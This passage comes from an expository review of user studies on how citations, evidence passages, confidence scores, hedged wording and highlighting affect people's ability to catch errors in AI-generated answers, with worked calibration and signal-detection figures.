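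Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves, which people could notice without opening a source. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so the difference may partly reflect the particular questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions.

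*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations in a chatbot that analyses data. Each citation opened a small window showing the steps and results behind a claim. In two crowd experiments, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, with these citations than with no explanation. They also tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with the underlying code, perhaps because most people find a list of steps easier to follow than code.

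### Passages, whole articles and AI explanations

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied how much evidence to show people, using 162 members of the public. An AI had filled in a table of facts about three popular science articles, such as where a study took place, what technology it used and what it found. The researchers had made about 30% of the entries wrong by asking a model for plausible mistakes. For example, one article reported a study that used camera traps, and the wrong entry named drones with thermal cameras.

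One group checked the entries against the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the entry in a standard keyword search. A third saw an AI's explanation of the entry. The table shows the results, with H, F, d′ and c estimated from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates.

| Evidence shown | Time per entry | Accuracy | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 |
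| Three passages | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.15 |

All three groups beat the 70% they would have scored by accepting every entry. Their accuracy did not differ significantly, and they were similarly able to tell right entries from wrong ones. They differed mainly in how readily they accepted an entry. People who saw the AI's explanation accepted nearly all the right entries and more than half of the wrong ones, while those who saw passages were the strictest. Irons and colleagues conclude that passages are a good compromise between speed and accuracy. These estimates support that conclusion if catching errors is especially important, but they provide little evidence that the explanation or the passages made people better judges than the full article did.

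The explanations were also more misleading than an honest check would be, because the researchers had instructed the model to justify every entry, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected. They told participants that a different AI would "check the answer and explain why it thinks the answer is correct or not", so participants read an argument for the entry believing it was an independent check. A model instructed to look for mistakes might have caused less overreliance.

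People who read explanations also trusted the AI that had filled in the table more than people who read passages or articles did, although they rated the explanations themselves no more trustworthy than the others rated the passages or articles.

For simple facts, such as a location, accuracy hardly differed between the groups. For lists and summaries, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with the AI explanation. People given passages were also less accurate than those given the full article, though not significantly, and they accepted fewer of the lists and summaries.

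The search method may help explain this. It used the entry itself as the query, so it returned paragraphs that shared words with the entry. If an entry says a study used drones and none of these paragraphs mentions one, a reader has good reason to doubt the claim. But if an entry lists three threats to a species and the paragraphs mention only two, the third could be wrong or could appear elsewhere in the article. Readers who can't tell which may prefer to reject the entry, as Irons and colleagues suggest. A link to the full article beside the paragraphs would let them check, though this would take some time.

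### How often people look at the evidence

Irons and colleagues kept a participant's results for an article only if the participant opened the full text or, in the other two groups, opened the passages or explanations for at least four of the five entries. This was reasonable for comparing types of evidence, but in everyday use many people never look at the evidence. According to Pew data in PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*, people clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Most of those visits were probably casual searches, so people who have to judge an answer are likely to look more often.

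People looked at the evidence much more often in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate the energy it took to build. Each claim came with two documents that people could open on the same screen. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim they judged, and only three never opened any.

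The convenient layout may explain part of the difference from Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which people had to open outside websites. But the task also encouraged people to read, because they had to imagine they were publishing fact-checks and choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. In early trials, when the researchers asked only whether each claim was true, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit so that people would also pay attention to the AI.

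Explanations made people less likely to open all the documents. Among those who saw only the AI's verdict and its certainty, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also saw an explanation. But the three groups were about equally good at deciding when to use the AI's verdict. Overall, people used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones.

This is encouraging, since explanations had increased overreliance in several other experiments. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations that refer closely to the evidence may make mistakes easier to notice. But every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved decisions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so the result is also not independent of the weak correlation between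 trust and behaviour described earlier.

The researchers removed the sources' names and told people to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Some people still tried to guess where the documents came from, and several took statistics as a sign of quality. A document could therefore have seemed more credible because it included numbers, whether or not they were right.

### Citations that nobody checks

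Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations affect people who don't read them. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some people saw citations found by searching the web for the answer's text, while others saw random links from earlier participants' questions.

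Answers without citations had an average rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for those with one citation and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant.

According to the paper's abstract, even random citations increased trust, but its results support this only weakly. In its statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, while random ones raised it by only about 0.13. The paper reports no direct test of the 0.13-point difference. With roughly 900 ratings of answers with random citations and 1,100 of answers without any, that difference is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. People rated answers with random citations significantly lower than answers with relevant ones, which suggests that some of them noticed the difference.

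Few of them could have noticed it by reading the cited pages. The citations appeared as small numbers, and people had to hover over one to see the web address. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. The researchers counted hovering as a check, so even these people may not have read a page. People who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot less on later questions.

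The researchers measured trust but did not score the answers, so the experiment can't show whether citations made people accept more mistakes. The researchers found even the relevant citations only after the chatbot had written each answer, by searching for pages that matched it. Such a search tends to find pages that agree with the answer, so the citations are weaker evidence than they appear.

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) saw similar behaviour when 20 people used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, inside a web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but people did not feel they needed to check them. When they did check a fact, they often turned to the same sources Copilot used, so checking would not have revealed mistakes in those sources.

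## Confidence scores and hedged wording

An evaluator who won't open a source may still glance at a confidence score beside the answer. The chatbot could tell the man with high blood pressure that it is 70% confident that the painkiller is safe for him, or it could begin with "I'm not sure, but". He can read either quickly and without medical knowledge. Whether the 70% helps him depends on where it came from and what he thinks it means.

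### Where the number comes from

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and developers can turn these probabilities into a confidence score. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this for multiple-choice questions by taking the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and scaling them to add up to 1. For short written answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability of "true". This step is useful because the probability of a sentence is not the probability that it is correct. A model might split its probability between "short-term use is fine" and "yes, for a few days", so that each looks unlikely although they mean the same thing.

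Many commercial models don't reveal their word probabilities, so developers often ask the model how confident it is. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what these statements measure. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, then decided in a separate step whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In models that answered without reasoning first, word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. In reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. On one test, a model gave more than 98% of its answers a confidence of 100, so its ratings carried almost no information.

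It also matters whether the developer asks for a confidence score before or after the model solves the problem. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the two. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its confidence on maths problems beforehand, the ones it went on to get right were no more likely to have a high score than the ones it got wrong. When it gave its rating afterwards, a right answer had a higher score than a wrong one about 79% of the time.

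A third method, which Jain and colleagues used for routing, counts how often the model repeats its answer. If the model answers that the painkiller is safe in 14 of 20 samples, the confidence is 70%. With only 20 samples, chance alone typically moves the score by about ten percentage points, so another 20 could easily give 60% or 80%.

More samples would make the agreement score steadier but would not turn it into the probability that the answer is right, because a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in 20 out of 20 samples. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes agreement as a measure of how strongly the model favours its answer.

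*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined this problem with data from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA, a set of hard four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, repeated its answers less consistently but was no less accurate. These models are old, though a smaller check on newer Claude models found similar overconfidence. Ding also compared how often answers matched, stated confidence and the probability of "true" on 50 GPQA questions, and none was clearly better than the others.

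### Why a calibrated score can miss the errors

A score is calibrated if answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Researchers usually measure this by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that is correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |average confidenceₖ − share correctₖ|

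Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total.

Developers can correct a badly calibrated score if they have questions with known answers. Suppose that on 200 of these questions, 14 of the 20 samples agree, giving a score of 70%. If only 110 of those 200 answers are right, the interface should show 55% instead. In practice, developers fit a curve through all the levels of confidence. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression fits a staircase that never steps down.

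*BAS* (2026) reports that isotonic regression cut calibration error on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from a typical 60–90% to low single digits. How well this correction works depends on how closely the test questions resemble the ones users ask. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, in one test, training models to give better-calibrated confidence cut the error roughly in half on familiar kinds of questions, to 9.7%, but left it at 18.2% on unfamiliar ones.

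The corrected score of 55% in the example matches the share of answers that are right, but it doesn't show which 90 of the 200 answers are wrong. Recalibration also leaves the ranking of answers largely unchanged, because an answer that scored higher than another before never scores lower than it afterwards. For example, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested a small model that answered questions about medical images, and the chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one was 58.6% both before and after Platt scaling.

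Researchers call this chance the AUC, for "area under the curve". An AUC of 0.5 means the score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means it separates them perfectly. The AUC measures discrimination, as d′ does, and under the usual assumptions an AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the extreme example of a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5. They report that real scores on factual questions mostly have an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, a developer would have to withhold 52% of the correct answers. With an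 AUC of 0.85, the developer would still have to withhold about 28% of them.

### Percentages, labels, frequencies and hedges

A designer who has a score still has to decide how to present it. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) summarise earlier research on communicating uncertainty, which found that numbers are precise but even experts often misinterpret them. People tend to find words more intuitive, although words are less precise. *When Should I Trust This?* adds that people interpret phrases such as "very confident" in widely different ways.

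| Format | Example | How the man might misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "70% confident" | He thinks that 70% of the answer is true |
| Verbal label | "Medium confidence" | He imagines a much higher or lower probability than the designer meant |
| Frequency | "Of 10 answers like this, 7 were right" | He assumes that the other questions were as hard as his |
| First-person hedge | "I'm not sure, but it seems safe" | He takes it as a routine legal precaution |
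| Impersonal hedge | "It's not clear, but it seems safe" | He thinks that doctors don't know, when only the chatbot is unsure |

A frequency makes clear what is being counted, so "7 of 10 answers were right" is hard to misread as a claim about how much of one answer is true. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment on house prices that used quantile dot plots, which show a forecast as a set of equally likely outcomes, one per dot. The plots made people slow down and think more analytically. This result is encouraging, but the plots showed a range of possible prices, which is different from the chance that a medical answer is wrong.

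Some users do misread confidence percentages. For *When Should I Trust This?*, researchers interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them several designs. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between interpretations during the interview. Most preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, even though they disagreed about what the percentages measured.

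The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. For health advice, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways respondents checked answers. They more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot gave. This may be sensible, since some stated scores provide little information.

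### What users believe without a score

Most chatbots don't display a confidence score, so people have to judge an answer from its wording. Steyvers and colleagues measured how much information is lost this way. They showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, but not its confidence, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. They chose questions across a wide range of model confidence, so between 37% and 50% of the answers were wrong.

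| Model | Type of question | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

These results correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and 0.3 to 0.4 for people. The word probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

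In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanations. People gave higher probabilities when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence that gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence.

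Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They had assigned the wording without regard to that confidence, so they kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used an interface that consistently matched wording to confidence, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to pay more attention to the wording.

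In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose their own answers, and these were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence, even though people's estimates were better. People agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people what the right answer is. The man with high blood pressure could call a pharmacist after such a warning, but the participants had to answer without anyone's help.

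Telling a model to sound unsure can also introduce mistakes. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered a physics question by saying that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to express doubt, it wrote that the carts might move in different directions, which is impossible. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that rewrites answers so that their hedges match a calibrated score, but it used language models rather than people to judge how confident the new wording sounded.

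### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim and colleagues tested hedges on people in September 2023. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. One group had no AI, while the others saw answers from a fictional search engine, and half of the answers were wrong. In two of these groups, the researchers added a hedge to half of the answers, worded either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but").

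People who saw first-person hedges were right 72.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% for people who saw the same answers without hedges. With impersonal hedges, accuracy was 67.9%, not significantly different from accuracy without hedges. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hedge, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person wording works better than impersonal wording. People who had no AI were right 74.2% of the time.

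The researchers added hedges to both right and wrong answers, so participants could not tell from a hedge whether an answer was right. In the table, H and F are the estimated rates at which a typical participant accepted right and wrong answers. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis, and d′ and c are calculated from H and F.

| Answers shown | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
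| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

Within each group, a hedge made people less willing to accept the answer but hardly improved their ability to tell whether it was right. However, the first-person group had a higher d′ than the group that saw no hedges, even on answers without a hedge. Occasional hedges may have made these people more careful in general, or the difference may be due to chance.

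Hedging at random would do harm if the AI were usually right. If it were right 90% of the time and these acceptance rates stayed the same, people would be about 2 percentage points less accurate on answers with a first-person hedge than on unhedged answers, and about 9 points less accurate on answers with an impersonal hedge. To be useful, hedges have to appear mostly on wrong answers, which requires a confidence score that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones well.

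People also interpreted the two kinds of hedge differently. Those who saw first-person hedges more often attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations (20.7%, compared with 7.4%). Those who saw impersonal hedges more often thought the question was hard or the available information conflicted. The first-person group was also less inclined to use the system again. A company that wants people to return would therefore have a reason to choose the impersonal wording, even though it was the first-person wording that significantly improved accuracy.

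Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used similar medical questions to test a numerical display. One group of 48 people saw a bar showing GPT-4o mini's self-reported uncertainty about its whole answer. They were right 61.7% of the time, compared with 65.7% for people who saw no score, a difference that was not statistically significant. The bar did make people less confident in their final answers. One possible reason it did not improve accuracy is that a model's self-reported confidence often remains high when its answer is wrong.

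### Small changes in trust

The experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* was much larger, with 5,151 American adults, but it measured people's impressions rather than their decisions. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The answer came with a confidence indicator, source icons, both or neither. The indicator showed high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. People rated the answer, learned whether it was correct, and then rated the chatbot again.

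On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on average and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. The difference is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, even though the percentage version showed 85% for high confidence and 30% for low. People who took 30% literally should have thought the answer was probably wrong. The type of indicator also made little difference. Plain labels led to slightly more trust than percentages, and no indicator made a significant difference to perceived accuracy after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

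The differences in trust between indicators disappeared once people knew whether the answer was right, as one would expect, since they no longer needed an indicator to guess. Trust then depended overwhelmingly on correctness, with a gap of almost two standard deviations between right and wrong answers. A chatbot that had warned of its own mistake arguably deserved more trust on the next question than one that had been confidently wrong, but people's ratings reflected this only slightly.

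People in the interviews had predicted a much stronger reaction to confident mistakes than the experiment found. One said that he would probably never use AI again after such a mistake. In the experiment, trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when people learned that an answer was wrong. Across right and wrong answers together, it fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence indicator and 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Part of that small difference may be because high confidence had raised people's trust beforehand, so it had further to fall. People might react more strongly if they used the same chatbot for weeks and saw its confident answers fail repeatedly.

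### When the AI is confidently wrong

A good confidence display can improve judgment overall but make some errors harder to catch. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Suppose also that a calibrated display marks 800 of the answers "90% confident" and the other 200 "40% confident". Then 80 answers in the first group and 120 in the second are wrong.

Without the display, the evaluator accepts 75% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, as in the earlier example. With it, we assume the evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones when they are marked "90%", but only 50% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones when they are marked "40%".

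| Confidence shown | Wrong answers | Accepted without the display | Accepted with the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 44 | 60 |
| 40% | 120 | 66 | 36 |
| Total | 200 | 110 | 96 |

The display raises the evaluator's accuracy from 69% to 79% and d′ from 0.55 to 1.13. But the evaluator now accepts 60 of the 80 confident errors, up from 44. If the most harmful mistakes are among those errors, the display could do more harm than good.

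The evaluator still does slightly worse than someone who accepts every answer, who would be right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted every answer marked "90%" and rejected every answer marked "40%" would be right 84% of the time, without knowing anything about the subject. This works only because the lower score is below 50%. If it were 60%, rejecting those answers would discard more right ones than wrong ones. The evaluator could then use the score to decide which answers to check, but would still need some way to check them.

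Asking the AI again may not expose a confident error. On 28% of the GPQA questions in Ding's data, GPT-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer to every participant who tried the question, even though participants wrote their own prompts. Asking a second model may not help either, because Ding found signs that GPT and Claude models share some of their confident mistakes. If the chatbot wrongly assumes that the man's kidneys are healthy, all 20 of its answers could rest on that assumption, and the display would show 100%.

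## Highlighting parts of an answer

An interface can highlight the words or sentences in an answer that seem doubtful, which a single confidence score can't do. This shows an evaluator with little time where to look. If the chatbot's answer to the man with high blood pressure ran to a page, a red highlight on the sentence about kidneys could save him from reading the rest closely. But if the mistake was in another sentence, the highlight could make him less likely to find it.

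### How marks change where people look

Thorough searching is hard even without marks. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) point out that people don't clearly remember where they have already looked and can rarely check every item in a complex scene. Even experts often miss rare targets. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) cites a study in which researchers slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into a clinic's normal work, and trained readers missed the cancer 30% of the time.

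Computer-aided detection is software that marks suspicious areas of a medical image. Kunar tested how such marks affect people by showing 1,000 mammograms to 20 adults without medical training. Of the 100 mammograms that contained a cancer, 60 had a red box around the cancer, 20 had no box, and 20 had a box in the wrong place. Of the 900 healthy images, 225 had a box. Participants knew that the boxes could be wrong or missing.

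When the boxes appeared together with the image, people missed 26% of the cancers overall. They missed the fewest when the box was in the right place, more when it was misplaced, and the most when there was no box. The advantage of a misplaced box over no box may be misleading, because people only had to say whether the image contained a cancer. Someone who mistook the contents of a misplaced box for a cancer still got credit for finding the real one. Measured by d′, people were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue when the box was misplaced.

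This experiment had no group that worked without boxes, but earlier experiments by Kunar and colleagues included that comparison. Correct marks helped people find cancers, but people missed many more cancers when the mark was absent or in the wrong place.

Some of this neglect is reasonable. In Kunar's experiment, 26% of the images with a box contained a cancer, compared with 3% of those without one. Someone who knew this would have good reason to spend less time on images without a box, and would then miss more of the cancers in them.

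Whether marks help overall depends on what share of the errors they cover. Suppose an evaluator misses 30% of errors without marks. With marks, the evaluator misses 10% of the marked errors and 45% of the unmarked ones. If the marks cover 60% of the errors, total misses fall to 24%. If they cover 30%, total misses rise to about 35%. In this example, marks reduce total misses only if they cover more than about 43% of the errors.

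Warnings only partly solve the problem. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports three experiments in which a mild warning about the marks did little. Telling people outright not to use the marks reduced both misses and false alarms when the marks were wrong, but when cancers were rarer, it reduced only false alarms. In all three experiments, people still made more mistakes when a mark was wrong.

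Text differs from a mammogram because people usually read it in order and can understand most of the words. But someone skimming a long report, like someone examining a mammogram, has to decide where to slow down and when to stop.

### What a mark can mean

Suppose the chatbot writes, "A few days of this painkiller should be fine for a twinge in your back, because your kidneys are healthy," but the man's kidneys are damaged and he never mentioned them.

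A low probability often means only that the model could have phrased the sentence in several ways. The model might have given "twinge" a probability of only 3%, because "pain", "ache" and "strain" would also have fitted. It might have given "healthy" a probability of 95% after "because your kidneys are". A display that shades every word below 50% would then shade "twinge", which is accurate, but not "healthy", the word that could hurt him.

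Word probabilities were more useful in the multiple-choice experiments described earlier because the model's choice between the letters A and B was a choice between answers, whereas many word choices in a sentence affect only its style.

Other kinds of mark would treat the same sentence differently:

| Meaning of the mark | Where it comes from | Effect on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable word | The model's word probabilities | Marks "twinge" but not "healthy" |
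| Doubtful claim | A score for each claim, from the model or from a comparison with a source | Marks the claim about his kidneys if the checker notices that nothing supports it |
| Likely edit | Records of what people changed in similar texts | Marks "healthy" if earlier readers had corrected such assumptions |
| Link to a source | A match between the answer and a document or data field | Links "a few days" to a drug trial and leaves the claim about his kidneys without a link |

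Marking a claim as doubtful warns the reader to be careful, while linking it to a source gives the reader a reason to believe it. If both appear as yellow highlighting, the reader could easily confuse them. Marks can also show which words most influenced an AI's verdict, as in the earlier film-review example. Yao (2026) tested this kind of mark on people judging whether news items were true, in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*. When the AI was wrong, people's final answers matched its verdict about 61% of the time, whether or not they saw the marks.

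Highlighting cannot mark a missing warning, because there is no text to highlight. An interface could put a note in the margin where something seems to be missing, but the software would first have to detect the omission.

### Marks on words and steps in medical answers

Villavicencio and colleagues compared scores at three levels of detail. Their 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which got four of them wrong. Participants could open the links in its answers or search the web in a panel on the same screen.

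Forty-eight people saw each display. Some saw no scores, and some saw the whole-answer bar described in the previous section. Others saw individual words shaded red, darker for less probable words, and could choose to highlight only words above a certain level of uncertainty. The rest saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score based on the model's own estimate.

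In the table, d′ and c follow from the acceptance rates.

| Scores shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 0.90 | −0.49 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 0.87 | −0.48 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 1.02 | −0.70 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Word-level marks significantly increased agreement with the AI, from 67.4% to 73.0%, and people accepted more of both its right and its wrong answers. The small rise in d′, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, could easily be due to chance. The marks were meant to show doubt, but they mainly made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, possibly because people assumed the unshaded words were safe. Some participants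 found that the shading guided their attention, while others called it visual noise.

By contrast, people who saw the step-level diagram opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people without scores, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also more likely to say they had relied on the AI's answer, but they did not agree with the AI more and were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores as a substitute for checking elsewhere.

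Checking outside sources less often did no measurable harm here, perhaps because checking did not help much on such hard questions. One participant who reported careful web searches and high confidence got only half of the answers right. The remaining checks were also better targeted. People with the diagram searched and opened links more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, while people with word marks or no scores showed no significant difference. However, on questions that a good source could settle, a display that halves the use of links could lead people to miss more errors.

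The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these effects, because the word scores came from probabilities while the step scores came from the model's own estimates, and the diagram also rearranged the answer. A diagram without scores might have discouraged checking just as much. The researchers also tested many outcomes, so some weaker results could be due to chance.

### Marks on code that programmers are likely to change

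*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared highlighting code that the model had given a low probability with highlighting code that a programmer was likely to edit. Thirty employees of a technology company had ten minutes to correct each of three short programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model. One program had no highlights, one had the low-probability code highlighted, and one had the likely edits highlighted.

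To find the likely edits, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to correct the same programs. They marked whatever at least four of six people had changed. They then set the threshold for improbable code so both methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

| | No marks | Improbable code | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
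| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of marks (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

People worked significantly faster with likely edits marked than with improbable code marked. The difference in speed between marking likely edits and marking nothing was less clear (p = 0.066). The study also ran tests on people's programs to measure whether they had fixed the errors, rather than only asking for opinions. The differences in tests passed were large but not significant. This is unsurprising, since there were only 30 people and most of them ran out of time when they had no marks or had improbable code marked.

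The marks on improbable code often fell on correct words, such as "return", and programmers mostly ignored them. They changed 26% of the marked pieces, compared with 23% of the same pieces when unmarked. For marks on code likely to be edited, the figures were 65% with marks and 47% without. So a mark did not make people change code unless they could see a plausible reason to.

The likely edits were close to an answer key, because other programmers had already corrected the same code. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to new code from records of past edits, which would include style changes and omit errors that programmers had missed. The tool could therefore be least helpful with the errors that are hardest for people to find.

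People can follow a correct mark and still submit a faulty program. One program converted numbers to base 7 but added an extra 0 to every result, and that 0 was the only likely edit marked. Deleting it made the program pass all the tests but left it wrong in a special case that the tests did not cover. Three of the nine people who saw the mark submitted this version, about the same share as in the other groups, so the mark did not clearly cause the mistake. But they submitted it after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 for those without marks and 9.1 for those with improbable code marked. In interviews, several participants said they took a lack of marks as a sign that the code was correct.

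### Colours for accuracy

Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, asked 208 IBM employees to rate ways of showing how well an answer matched a source. In the first of two experiments, the answer listed films that Beyoncé had starred in, and about half of it was wrong. Participants saw the answer beside a source text they were told to treat as accurate. The displays coloured every part of the answer on a scale from red to green, coloured only the doubtful parts, or added numerical scores. Each display had one version that scored single terms and another that scored whole phrases.

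People preferred the display that coloured every phrase. On a seven-point scale, it raised their trust in the AI from 2.63 to 3.31 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second, which used medical and workplace questions. They also found the answer easier to check in the first experiment (4.74, compared with 4.29 without colours), but the difference was not significant in the second. Numerical scores on single terms made checking seem harder in the second experiment, where the answers had more terms to score.

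These ratings don't show whether people found more errors, because the researchers never asked them to use the colours to find any. The colours were also accurate by design, since the researchers assigned the scores by hand in the first experiment and compared the altered answer with a correct original in the second. A real product has no such original, so its colours could be wrong, and people might like and trust them just as much.

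It may be reasonable to put more trust in an AI that points out its own mistakes. In both experiments, trust rose among people who had thought the unmarked answer inaccurate and fell among those who had thought it accurate. Do and colleagues suggest that the colours may help calibrate trust. But only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had thought the answer accurate, and people who start with unusually high ratings tend to give lower ones later anyway.

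### Links between statements and facts

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) included a controlled test of how well people detect errors in highlighted reasoning, and the results were worse than people's liking for colours might suggest. The researchers had models mark the key facts in a question and the places where their reasoning used them. In a maths problem, for example, the number of apples would have the same colour in the question and in the calculation. The researchers showed 63 students answers, half of them wrong, to maths and reading-comprehension questions. Some students saw the coloured version and others saw the same text without colours. They had up to two minutes for each answer.

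| Version | Average time | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without colours | 62.4 s | 78.8% | 27.8% | 1.39 | −0.11 |
| With colours | 47.3 s | 84.5% | 45.2% | 1.14 | −0.45 |

Students who saw the colours were about a quarter faster but caught only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% for the others. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, but it could easily explain the smaller gains on right answers. A colour shows that the reasoning mentions a fact from the question, but the reasoning can still use that fact wrongly. Students may have taken the matching colours as evidence that someone had already checked the answer.

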